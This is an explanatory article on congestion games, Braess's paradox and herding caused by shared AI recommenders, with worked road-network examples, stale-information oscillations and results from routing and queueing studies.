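# Shared AI recommenders and congestion: Braess's paradox, herding, partial adoption and randomised choices

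## What are selfish routing, Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox?

Selfish routing is the traffic pattern that results when every traveller takes their own quickest route and ignores the delay this causes to others. It can be slower on average than a pattern a planner could have arranged. Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, is an extreme case in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower, although each driver still picks the quickest route available. These ideas come from road planning but are also relevant to navigation apps and other shared recommenders. A shared recommender is a single system whose advice many users or software agents act on at about the same time.

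### Congestion games, equilibrium and optimum

A congestion game is a model in which players choose among resources, and each resource gets worse as more players choose it. On a road network, the resources are roads, and each driver chooses a route from start to destination. A route is worse the longer it takes. Each road has a delay function, which gives the time needed to drive along it at each level of traffic.

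Most of the theory is "nonatomic", meaning that it treats each driver as so small a part of the traffic that one driver changing route has no noticeable effect on anyone else's travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, make this assumption for most of their analysis, and give a car on a highway system and a packet in a communication network as examples.

A Wardrop equilibrium is a split of traffic in which no single driver can save time by switching routes. All the routes in use between two points therefore take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. When delays rise smoothly with traffic, an equilibrium always exists. There may be more than one, but they all have the same total travel time. The concept describes a steady state, such as a rush hour that the same commuters repeat every day. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026)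 notes that real traffic varies over time and may never settle.

The system optimum is the split of traffic with the lowest average travel time. It can differ from the equilibrium because drivers choosing a road consider only their own travel time. If x drivers use a road with delay d(x), one more driver spends d(x) on the road and adds x · d′(x) to the combined time of the others, where d′ is the rate at which the delay grows with the number of drivers. At the system optimum, traffic is split as it would be if every driver took both amounts into account.

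The price of anarchy is the average travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the average travel time at the system optimum, so a value of 1 means that selfish routing does not increase average travel time above the optimum.

### Pigou's two roads

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the simplest example in 1920. In a modern version, two roads join a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. Everyone therefore takes the narrow road and spends 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, those on the wide road would still spend 60 minutes, those on the narrow road would spend 30, and the average would be 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

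Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible value on any network with linear delays, where each road's delay is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. The bound has a short proof. Let a road's delay be ax + b when its traffic is x, let f be its traffic at equilibrium, and let g be its traffic at the system optimum.

1. Hold travel times at their equilibrium values. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving everyone to the routes of the optimum cannot reduce the total. Summed over all roads, (af + b)f is at most (af + b)g.
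2. The right-hand side equals the sum of (ag + b)g, which is the total time at the optimum, plus the sum of a(f − g)g.
3. The product (f − g)g is never more than f²/4. The second sum is therefore at most a quarter of the total time at equilibrium.

The equilibrium total is thus at most the optimum total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that with steeper delay functions the ratio has no upper limit, although selfish traffic never takes more total time than twice the volume of traffic would take if routed optimally.

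Pigou's example is inefficient, but it is not Braess's paradox, because closing either road leaves everyone at 60 minutes or more. Two parallel roads can never produce the paradox. In *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (2006), Milchtaich proved that a network with one origin and one destination can show it only if the network is not "series-parallel", meaning it cannot be built by joining pieces end to end and side by side. A network with a link that crosses between two routes cannot be built this way.

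### The 4,000-driver Braess network

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes, through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and the travel time on each, in minutes, is the number of drivers using it divided by 100. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes.

The two routes are mirror images, so drivers split evenly. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

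Now a one-way shortcut opens from A to B, and it takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, and others follow. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute alternative. Everyone ends up on Start–A–B–End, and every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

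Between these two extremes, let p be the shortcut share, the fraction of drivers on the new road, and let the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000(1 + p) cars and takes 20(1 + p) minutes. The travel times are:

- on the shortcut route: 40 + 40p minutes
- on either old route: 65 + 20p minutes
- on average: p(40 + 40p) + (1 − p)(65 + 20p) = 65 − 5p + 20p² minutes

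The average falls at first, because a few drivers gain a lot from the shortcut while the narrow roads still have room. It reaches its minimum of 64.69 minutes at p = 1/8, returns to 65 at p = 1/4, and then rises to 80. The system optimum therefore puts 500 drivers on the shortcut, and the price of anarchy in this network is 80/64.69, or about 1.24.

The gain at the optimum is small and very unevenly spread. The 500 drivers on the shortcut take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5, which is 2.5 minutes more than before the new road opened. The optimum is also unstable, since any of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by switching to the shortcut. When a share p of drivers take the shortcut, it is 25 − 20p minutes quicker than the old routes, so it is still quicker even when everyone takes it.

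### How the paradox depends on demand

The same shortcut can help, harm or do nothing, depending on how many people drive. With N drivers, the journey without the shortcut takes N/200 + 45 minutes. As long as N is at most 4,500, everyone takes the shortcut once it opens, and the journey then takes N/50 minutes. The two times are equal at N = 3,000, and below that the shortcut makes every driver's journey quicker.

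Above 4,500 drivers, the narrow roads would take more than 45 minutes if everyone used them, so some drivers return to the wide roads. Traffic settles when each narrow road takes 45 minutes and every journey takes 90. Fewer drivers take the shortcut as the total number rises, and none take it at 9,000.

| Drivers | Minutes without the shortcut | Minutes with it, at equilibrium | Drivers on the shortcut |
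|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | all |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | all |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | all |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | all |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | half |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | none |

The harm is greatest at 4,500 drivers. With that many drivers, no one uses the shortcut in the system optimum, and the price of anarchy is 90/67.5 = 4/3, the maximum possible under the theorem.

Braess's original example behaves in the same way. In *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of his article, a new link raises the equilibrium time from 83 to 92 when demand is 6 units. At a demand of 2, all drivers use the link and the outcome is optimal, and at a demand of 20, nobody uses it. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a post by the transport consultancy Veitch Lister, cites a 1997 calculation by Pas and Principio that the link is harmful when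 demand is between 2.58 and 8.89. The post also argues that the example is contrived, because the new link has to run in the one direction that joins the two narrow roads. It also objects that each extra car has to slow the narrow roads ten times as much as the wide ones, when a factor of two or three would be more realistic.

How common the paradox is on real networks is disputed. In *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, Moreira and Zverovich (2026) kept Braess's layout but gave each road a class, from motorway down to local road, with slower travel in lower classes. When they drew the classes at random, the paradox was usually very rare. With ten equally likely classes and free-flow time rising by 10% from each class to the next, for example, at most about 1.1% of the draws allowed it at any level of demand. They also cite a 2006 theorem by Valiant and Roughgarden that seems to conflict with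 this: in large random networks, there is very probably some level of demand at which removing some set of roads speeds everyone up. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows a free choice of the demand and of the roads to remove, whereas a real city's demand and road network are given.

### The road closures in Seoul, Stuttgart and New York

Reports that traffic improved in three cities after they closed roads do not prove that Braess's paradox occurs in practice. To show the paradox, a study would need to find that the same number of drivers travelled faster because they could no longer use a particular link. Popular accounts often treat the three cities as proof. For example, Third Bit's *Braess's Paradox*, a blog post, states that the paradox "is not theoretical" because traffic improved in all three.

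Stuttgart's experience most closely matches the form of the paradox. According to an account Murchland published in 1970, large investments in city-centre roads brought no improvement until the city closed a cross-street. Moreira and Zverovich call this "consistent with" the paradox, and that cautious wording seems right because the evidence is essentially an anecdote.

Seoul has much better data, which suggest a different explanation. On 1 July 2003 the city closed the 5.8 km Cheonggye elevated highway and halved the lanes of the street beneath it. According to Seoul Solution, the corridor had carried more than 168,000 cars a day. *The loss of road capacity and self-compliance* (Chung, Hwang and Bae, 2012) reports that speeds fell immediately afterwards, while subway use rose and road trips fell. An earlier study, *The Impacts of Cheonggye Stream Restoration on Traffic and Travel Behavior*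 (Hwang and Sohn, 2004), found that some drivers had also changed their routes or left home earlier. So demand changed, whereas the standard paradox assumes it is constant.

In *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, Levinson (2026) let the number of trips in Braess's original network respond to travel time. In his main case, adding the link raised the equilibrium travel time from 70.14 to 80.00 and cut demand from 3.66 to 3.33. Closing such a link should therefore make driving quicker and increase the number of trips. In Seoul, however, the number of road trips fell, which looks more like people giving up a journey that had become harder.

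New York supplies two cases. The city closed 42nd Street for Earth Day on 22 April 1990, and Alvarez's *Want less traffic?* repeats a *New York Times* report that traffic flowed better than usual, but this was a single Sunday. The closure of parts of Broadway in 2009 had a proper evaluation, the New York City Department of Transportation's *Green Light for Midtown Evaluation Report* (2010). Taxi speeds rose by 7% in the affected area, but also by 5% in the comparison area to the east. Timed test drives on the crosstown streets took 13% longer than before. The department had made dozens of other changes at the same time, and taking Broadway out of one junction allowed 66% more green time for Sixth Avenue. The extra green time alone could explain faster traffic there, even if no driver changed route.

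The mathematics still holds, and the effect also occurs in physical systems. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a weight hanging from springs and strings that rises when someone cuts a taut string. For city streets, though, the evidence comes mostly from models. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reports a model-based calculation, rather than a trial, that identified six roads in Boston whose closure would reduce delay.

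### Shared recommenders, public advice and private advice

Equilibrium doesn't require drivers to work out their own routes. Roughgarden and Tardos credit Friedman with observing that the same equilibrium arises when a network protocol computes the quickest path for each user. A navigation app that accurately directs every driver to the quickest route would lead the 4,000 drivers to the same 80 minutes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) examines whether another kind of advice could do better on the Braess network.

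The adoption share, α, is the fraction of users who follow the recommender. It is separate from the shortcut share, p. With α = 1/2, 2,000 of the 4,000 drivers follow the advice, but p still depends on what the advice is and what the other 2,000 do. Adoption also matters for herding, in which so many followers take the same option that any one of them would do better by switching.

Advice is public when every follower receives the same message, such as a radio bulletin that recommends the shortcut. It is private when followers receive separate messages, which may send them to different options. With full adoption, private advice could in principle produce the system optimum by sending 500 drivers to the shortcut and 1,750 to each of the old routes. The 3,500 drivers on the old routes would then have to accept a 67.5-minute journey when a 45-minute one was available.

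## Is crowding caused by shared advice the same thing as Braess's paradox?

Crowding caused by shared advice is not necessarily Braess's paradox, because shared advice can cause two different harms. If a single follower could save time by ignoring the advice while everyone else carried on as before, the crowd is out of equilibrium and the harm is herding. If no follower could, the equilibrium itself causes the loss, as on the 4,000-driver Braess network once everyone uses the shortcut.

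This deviation test applies the definition of a Wardrop equilibrium to one driver at a time. It depends on the pattern of choices, not the reasoning behind them. Some authors instead use "herding" to describe the reasoning. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026), for example, attributes Braess's paradox mainly to rational choice and uses "herding" for travellers who tend to follow those who went before them. A shared recommender can create a herd even if its followers never see one another.

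### The two-road game

Herding is easiest to study on two identical roads between the same two places. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a version in which each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so an empty road takes 20 minutes and a road with everyone on it takes 100.

Let s be the share of drivers on road A. The average time is each road's time weighted by its share:

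- s(20 + 80s) + (1 − s)(20 + 80(1 − s)) = 20 + 80(s² + (1 − s)²)
- because s² + (1 − s)² = ½ + 2(s − ½)², this equals 60 + 160(s − ½)²

The average travel time is lowest when drivers split evenly and both roads take 60 minutes. The even split is also the only equilibrium, since at any other split one road is quicker and drivers on the slower one would gain by switching. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, and the average exceeds 60 minutes only when drivers fail to reach equilibrium.

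Suppose a recommender publicly names road A. A fraction α of drivers follow the tip and the others split evenly, so the share on A is α + (1 − α)/2, or (1 + α)/2. Substituting this for s gives an average of 60 + 40α² minutes.

| Adoption share (α) | Minutes on the recommended road | Minutes on the other road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 68 | 52 | 61.6 |
| 1/2 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

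A follower who took the other road would save 80α minutes, so this is herding at every level of adoption. The followers also bear the whole loss. They take 60 + 40α minutes, while the other drivers, who split evenly between the roads, average 60 however many people follow the tip. At low adoption, this loss has little effect on the average across all drivers. When one driver in five follows the tip, that average rises by only 1.6 minutes, but each follower loses 8.

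The formula assumes that the non-followers do not react. If they noticed the crowd and moved to the other road, they could restore the even split unless more than half of all drivers followed the tip.

When there are few drivers, the test has to include the switching driver's own effect on the road they switch to. Ezaki and colleagues did this for 50 language-model agents split 47 to 3, where one agent could have cut its travel time from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching.

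Two parallel roads never produce Braess's paradox, so it can't explain any of this loss. The theorem that rules it out assumes steady traffic, and *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (2016) notes that when traffic varies over time, the paradox can appear in some series-parallel networks. Two parallel roads seem to avoid it even then, since *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* (2010) proves that, in its model of time-varying traffic, the paradox cannot occur on networks built only from chains of parallel paths.

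### Applying the test to other patterns

The same network can produce either herding or Braess's paradox. A recommender would cause herding on the Braess network if it sent all 4,000 drivers along Start–A–End. They would take 85 minutes, while one driver who turned onto the shortcut at A would take about 40.

A pattern can fail the test without being harmful. The system optimum on the Braess network is one example. The test is therefore useful only once there is a loss to explain.

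| Pattern | Average minutes | Lowest possible average | Minutes saved by switching alone | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-road game, everyone on one road | 100 | 60 | 80 | herding |
| Braess network, everyone on Start–A–End | 85 | 64.69 | 45 | herding |
| Braess network, everyone on the shortcut | 80 | 64.69 | none | Braess's paradox |
| Braess network, system optimum | 64.69 | 64.69 | 22.5 for most drivers | no loss |
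| Pigou's roads, everyone on the narrow one | 60 | 45 | none | equilibrium loss, but not Braess's paradox |

Milchtaich gives another example, besides Pigou's roads, of an equilibrium loss without Braess's paradox, and in this one everyone could do better. Visitors to a seaside town choose between a near beach and a far one on Saturday and again on Sunday. At equilibrium they all go to the near beach on both days, and each loses 4 units to travel and crowding. If half went to the far beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each would lose only 3½. But no entry fee or closure could make everyone better off, whereas in Braess's paradox closing or slowing a road does. Identifying the paradox therefore also requires checking whether everyone would gain if an option disappeared or became worse.

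On real roads the test is a matter of degree, because nobody observes the trip a driver did not take. Two studies of students' journeys in Singapore measured each student's "regret", the extra time the student took compared with similar travellers. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) explains that low regret is necessary for equilibrium, because at equilibrium comparable people should take about the same time. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) reports a median regret of 4 minutes 40 seconds and a mean of nearly 6 minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Those figures exclude students with no regret and the top 5% of values, which can reflect sensor errors. They suggest that traffic is near equilibrium but not at it. In the two-road game at full adoption, by comparison, each follower could save 80 minutes out of 100.

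### Why forecasts that change behaviour are hard to make accurate

An obvious remedy for herding is to forecast the traffic that the advice itself will cause. This is difficult because the forecast changes the traffic it predicts. If an app predicts that road A will be quiet, drivers move there and it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call such forecasts self-negating in *Performative Prediction*, and Bottom (2000) calls such traffic messages "self-defeating prophecies" in *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*. Bottom points out that the effect is negligible when few drivers respond. An ordinary forecast is therefore good enough for a service with few users.

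The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate forecast can exist. Their argument is easy to state for the two-road game:

1. A forecaster announces that a share f of drivers will use road A, and drivers react so that the actual share is R(f).
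2. R(0) cannot be below 0, and R(1) cannot be above 1.
3. If R changes smoothly, without jumps, it must therefore equal f at some point between 0 and 1. A forecast at that point comes true.

Suppose drivers react so that R(f) = 1 − f. A forecast of 30% then puts 70% of drivers on road A, and a forecast of 70% puts 30% there. Only a forecast of 50% comes true. Replacing each forecast with the latest result would not reach 50%, because the forecasts would alternate between 30% and 70%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that, under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining settles when the data are not too sensitive to the model's predictions.

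The argument fails if everyone takes whichever road the forecast favours. The share on road A then drops from 100% to zero as the forecast share rises past 50%, so any forecast above or below 50% is wrong by more than 50 percentage points. A forecast of exactly 50% gives drivers no reason to prefer either road, so it is correct only if they happen to split evenly.

*Link Travel Time Prediction for Decentralized Route Guidance Architectures*, by Wunderlich, Kaufman and Smith, reports this problem in simulations. Their program alternated between simulating traffic and recalculating the quickest routes until the predicted times stopped changing. It gave the same route to all guided vehicles with the same location, destination and departure time. When fewer than 30% of vehicles used the guidance, it worked better than guidance based on current conditions. Above 30%, it was sometimes worse, and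 sometimes the program cycled between predictions without settling. In a simulated network based on Troy, Michigan, guided drivers no longer had an advantage when about half the vehicles were guided. At 80%, their trips were slightly longer than those of unguided drivers. This could not have happened if the forecasts had been accurate.

Part of the inaccuracy arose because the program recorded each road's travel time when vehicles left the road rather than when they entered it. Correcting this timing error completely kept the program from ever settling on a forecast. But Wunderlich and colleagues found that, on two parallel main roads with half the vehicles guided, correcting 70% of the error cut guided drivers' travel times by 6%.

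The economist W. Brian Arthur described the same difficulty using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that people want to visit only if few others go. If everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is full. Arthur concluded that no shared forecasting model could work. Volker Böhm replied that accurate forecasting rules exist in a large class of such models, but people fail to find them.

Traffic may be one of the easier cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that when an accident blocks a main road, historical data could probably train a model to predict the travel time on the detour, including the effect of other drivers taking it. This seems plausible as long as drivers respond as they did in the past. If many more of them start using the same app, the old data will understate the response.

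A forecast can also be accurate on average and still cause herding. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes behaviour jump. But he shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the two-road game, for example, an app could randomly forecast each morning that either 49% or 51% of drivers will take road A. If everyone took the road with the lower forecast, road A would carry all the traffic on about half the days and none on the rest. Its long-run average share of traffic would match the average forecast, but every journey would take 100 minutes.

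### What a perfect forecast would achieve

Suppose everyone follows a recommender that correctly predicts each day's traffic, including the effect of its own advice, and gives each user the route that will be quickest. No user can then save time by ignoring it, because it would have recommended any quicker route. The result is a Wardrop equilibrium, and herding disappears.

In the two-road game, sending half the followers to each road cuts the average travel time from 100 minutes to 60. The recommender has to do this through private advice, because a single public tip would put all the followers on the same road.

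On the Braess network, the same recommender correctly predicts 80-minute journeys over the shortcut, so better forecasting cannot help. If everyone instead followed a recommender whose map lacked the shortcut, every journey would take 65 minutes, as it did before the shortcut opened. But that advice would fail the deviation test, because any driver who discovered the shortcut could save 25 minutes by using it.

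Accurate prediction therefore stops herding but produces Braess's paradox wherever the network and the level of demand allow it. Preventing the paradox requires either removing the harmful option or having some drivers take a route that is slower for them.

### The "Braess's paradox" of generative AI

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) uses the name for a different problem. It models users who choose between a generative AI service and a human question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow. The AI service is better than the forum just after training, but its answers become outdated until the company trains it again. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it. The AI service can therefore weaken the forum by drawing users away and then become outdated itself, leaving users worse off than if it had never existed. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that this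 can happen even when the company chooses the training schedule that earns it the most revenue.

In one of the paper's examples, which lasts 20 rounds, the company trains the service only in the first round. Users are better off in total than they would have been with the forum alone until about round six, and worse off after that. The result depends on the training schedule, because if the company follows the one that maximises revenue, it trains the service seven times and users are better off in the long run.

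As Taitler and Ben-Porat say, this is analogous to Braess's paradox because adding an attractive option can leave everyone worse off. But the cause is almost the reverse of road congestion, where each extra driver slows the others down. In this model, extra users do not make the AI service any worse, and the harm comes from too few people using the forum.

No recommender tells users where to go in this example, so it is not herding on shared advice either. Users choose partly at random, favouring whichever option was better in the previous round. By the end of the 20 rounds, about a third of users still choose the AI service, although its answers have become almost worthless. Each of them would gain by returning to the forum, but the forum would be only about two-thirds as useful as if everyone used it.

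## Why can identical advice make traffic swing between options, and what stops it?

Identical advice makes traffic swing between options when it is based on old measurements and many people act on it at once. The recommended option fills up, the next measurement shows the other is emptier, and the crowd moves again. The swings die out if the crowd reacts weakly enough to each measurement, for example because few people follow the advice or because each follower switches only with some probability.

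Information is stale when it describes conditions from before the time people use it. Some staleness is unavoidable on roads because nobody knows how long a journey takes until a driver has finished it. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020), which studies the same problem in computer networks, notes that users choosing between parallel paths are certain to settle at a Wardrop equilibrium if their information is up to date, but may keep switching indefinitely if it is stale.

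### How a crowd follows its own old reports

In the two-road game, each road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it. Suppose every driver follows an app that reports the previous day's travel times.

1. On Monday slightly more than half the drivers use road A, and the app records that A was slower.
2. On Tuesday the drivers who used A switch to B, and those who used B stay there. Road B takes 100 minutes, while A is empty.
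3. On Tuesday night the app correctly reports that A was 80 minutes quicker.
4. On Wednesday everyone takes A, which now takes 100 minutes, and the cycle repeats.

Every journey from Tuesday onwards takes 100 minutes, although each report is accurate about the day it describes. If only a fraction α of drivers follow the app and the others split evenly, the followers still change road every day. The average journey then takes 60 + 40α² minutes, the same as when a recommender names the same road every day. The alternation is harder to detect, though, because each road averages 60 minutes over many days.

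Swings can also develop within a single rush hour. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated drivers choosing between a bypass and a two-lane freeway with one lane blocked by a stalled vehicle. The travel time shown for each route changed only when a vehicle completed that route. Whenever freeway congestion pushed drivers onto the bypass, traffic began to oscillate with a period of about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), which depended mainly on how long the queue near the stalled vehicle took to clear. Travel times on the two routes did not appear to approach equality, as a Wardrop equilibrium requires them to be equal.

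### Why the shortest queue can be the wrong choice

Michael Mitzenmacher studied the same effect in queues of computing jobs in *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000). In his model, jobs arrive at random, and each joins the queue at one of several servers. Processing a job takes one unit of time on average. A bulletin board lists the length of every queue but updates only every T units. Most of his simulations used 100 servers, with enough jobs to keep them busy 90% of the time.

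Sending each job to the shortest queue works best when the board is always current. When the information is even slightly old, this method does worse than picking a server at random, especially if the servers are busy. Mitzenmacher called the cause "herd behavior" and compared it to what happens when a supermarket announces a new checkout, which often quickly has the longest line.

A better rule was to pick two servers at random and join whichever had the shorter listed queue. Suppose the board lists ten of the 100 servers as empty, and about 90 jobs arrive per unit of time. If all the jobs go to those ten servers, each receives about nine per unit of time but can finish only one. Under the two-choice rule, a job goes to one of the ten only if its random pair includes at least one of them, which happens 19% of the time, so each of the ten receives about 1.7 jobs per unit of time. Their queues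 still grow until the next update, but much more slowly. With three random choices, each would receive about 2.4 jobs, which helps explain why two choices did better than three over a wide range of update intervals.

A job that picks one server at random spends an average of 10 units of time in the system. Under the two-choice rule, the average was 3.2 units when the information was 1 unit old, 4.9 when it was 5 units old and 6.7 when it was 10 units old. The advantage shrinks as the information ages, and a purely random choice is better once the information is old enough.

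Mitzenmacher also, in effect, tested partial adoption. Some jobs checked the whole board and joined the queue listed as shortest, while the rest kept to the two-choice rule.

| Age of information | Share of jobs joining the shortest listed queue | Their average time | Average time for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.67 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 5% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
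| 5 | 25% | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.89 | 6.81 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.94 | 8.24 |

When the information was fresh, jobs that followed the full board benefited even when a quarter of all jobs did so. When it was 5 units old, the benefit disappeared once about 5% of jobs followed the board, and at 10 units there was no benefit even at 1%. The share of followers at which herding starts to hurt them therefore depends on how old the information is. In some cases where followers had a worse average time, their times varied less, so a job with a deadline might still do better by joining the shortest listed queue.

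Two other changes broke up the herds. One was to give jobs information of different ages. When each job saw the queues as they had been at a random earlier time, T units ago on average, all the strategies that used the board did much better than when every job's information was exactly T units old. This supports staggering advice so that people who choose at the same moment do not all see the same information. But part of the gain probably came from the jobs that received nearly current information. Ages spread evenly between 0 and 2T gave much better results than ages between T/2 and 3T/2, which have the same average.

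The other change was to add each new job to the board as soon as it chose a server, without waiting for the next update. TranSend, a real distributed computing system, had "rapid oscillations in queue lengths", and its designers fixed them in essentially this way. In simulations with 100 servers and long gaps between updates, this rule did substantially better than the two-choice rule. A navigation app could do the same by counting the drivers it has already sent to each road, but it would still have to estimate how many other drivers were on their way.

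### Switching only some of the time

Drivers and internet traffic can change route repeatedly, unlike the jobs in Mitzenmacher's model, which choose once and then wait. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, analysed this case for general networks. In their model, very many small agents share a network, and a periodically updated bulletin board lists the delay on every link. From time to time, each agent compares its route with another and decides whether to switch.

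They proved that if agents always switch to the route with the lower listed delay, traffic oscillates however often the board updates. If agents instead switch with a probability that depends on how much time they expect to save, traffic converges to an equilibrium, provided the board updates often enough.

The two-road game shows why frequent updates are not enough. Suppose a randomly chosen fraction β of drivers reconsider between one update and the next, and those on the slower road always switch. Traffic settles into a permanent alternation in which the busier road carries a share 1/(2 − β) of drivers:

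- If the busier road carries a share h, then βh drivers leave it and (1 − β)h remain.
- For the pattern to repeat with the roads reversed, that remainder must equal the other road's old share, so (1 − β)h = 1 − h.
- Solving this gives h = 1/(2 − β).

If all drivers reconsider their route between updates, the busier road carries all the traffic. If half do, it carries two-thirds and is about 27 minutes slower than the other road. If a tenth do, it carries 52.6% and is 4.2 minutes slower. More frequent updates narrow the swings because fewer drivers have time to reconsider before the next update. The swings never stop, though, because a one-second difference in travel time makes as many drivers switch as a one-hour difference.

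In the same calculation, if an app prompted a different random tenth of drivers each day, instead of everyone at once, the average journey would fall from 100 minutes to 60.1. Every driver who switched would still end up on the slower road, but it would take only 4.2 minutes longer than the other.

Fischer and Vöcking found that oscillation is harder to avoid when delays rise more steeply with traffic and when the information can be older. Fischer's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (2007), states more exactly that traffic converges for any finite interval between updates, as long as agents keep their switching rate inversely proportional to both the length of that interval and the steepest slope of delay against traffic. For example, if information arrives half as often, agents should switch half as readily.

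Such caution could make traffic very slow to adapt. Fischer showed that a suitable way of sampling alternative routes can bring traffic close to equilibrium quickly, even when delays rise steeply with traffic. He also built a protocol that continuously adjusts how routers split traffic between paths. In detailed simulations with realistic web traffic, it converged quickly and significantly increased how much data the network carried.

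The equilibrium in these results is a Wardrop equilibrium, so gradual switching stops herding but not Braess's paradox. On the 4,000-driver Braess network, journey times would settle at 80 minutes.

### How weak the reaction has to be

We can calculate the limit in the two-road game. Suppose a fraction α of drivers follow an app that reports yesterday's times, while the rest split evenly between the roads and never switch. A follower who was on the slower road switches with a probability of μ times the difference in minutes between the two roads' times, capped at 1. If μ is 1/100, a 10-minute difference gives a 10% chance of switching.

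1. If road A carries a share ½ + e of all drivers, it is 160e minutes slower than road B.
2. Each follower on A therefore switches with probability 160μe.
3. When the imbalance is small, about half the followers are on A, so they make up a share α/2 of all drivers. The share of all drivers who switch is about α/2 × 160μe, or 80αμe.
4. The next day's imbalance is e − 80αμe, which equals (1 − 80αμ)e.

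A small imbalance is thus multiplied by about 1 − 80αμ each day. It dies out if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires αμ to be below 1/40. If αμ is below 1/80, the multiplier is positive and the imbalance shrinks without overshooting. If αμ is between 1/80 and 1/40, the busier road switches every day, but the imbalance still shrinks.

| Adoption share (α) | Switching probability per minute (μ) | Daily multiplier | What happens to a small imbalance |
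|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/160 | 0.5 | halves each day |
| 1 | 1/50 | −0.6 | swings from side to side but dies out |
| 1 | 1/20 | −3 | grows into full herding |
| 1/4 | 1/20 | 0 | almost disappears in a day |
| 1/10 | 1/20 | 0.6 | shrinks by 40% a day |

In the third row, 51% of drivers start on road A. That share changes to 47% the next day, then 60%, 12% and 100%, and after that everyone changes road every day. The next row uses the same switching rule, but only a quarter of drivers follow the app, and the imbalance almost disappears.

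Partial adoption and random switching stabilise traffic in the same way, because stability depends on the share of drivers who follow the app multiplied by the probability that each one switches. An app with twice as many followers can keep traffic just as stable by halving that probability. But this works only if the probability falls to zero as the difference in travel time between the roads does. If followers always switch to the quicker road, however small its advantage, lower adoption makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them.

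The limit on αμ in this calculation depends on the same two quantities as Fischer and Vöcking's condition: how steeply travel time rises with traffic and how old the information is. If a full road took 160 minutes longer than an empty one, instead of 80, the same imbalance would create twice the time gap, and the limit would fall from 1/40 to 1/80. Older information also lowers the limit. If the app's report were one day older, the next imbalance would be today's minus 80αμ times yesterday's. The imbalance would then die out only if αμ were below 1/80, and would do so without overshooting only if αμ were at most 1/320.

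A very weak reaction corrects imbalances slowly. With αμ at 1/8,000, the multiplier is 0.99 and an imbalance takes about 69 days to halve. That would be too slow to help after an accident, when the quickest route changes within minutes.

Drivers may also react more strongly than the app intends. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 and road A was 16 minutes slower than road B yesterday. Road A will still be 8 minutes slower today, so a follower does better to switch for certain than with the small probability the rule prescribes. This incentive disappears at αμ = 1/80, when yesterday's report no longer predicts which road will be quicker today. Above that value, an eager switcher loses time. In this simple model, self-interested drivers should therefore stop reacting more strongly before the reaction reaches the unstable range. However, they would have to notice that switching no longer saved time,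 and daily variation in traffic on real roads could easily hide this.

### Navigation apps and two Los Angeles freeways

Gradual switching may not stop the swings if the roads respond slowly. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled apps that update their advice while drivers are already travelling. In their model, traffic builds up on a road when more cars enter than leave. The share of drivers choosing a road rises or falls at a rate proportional to how much quicker or slower that road is than the average. This rule is gradual, like those that converge in Fischer and Vöcking's model.

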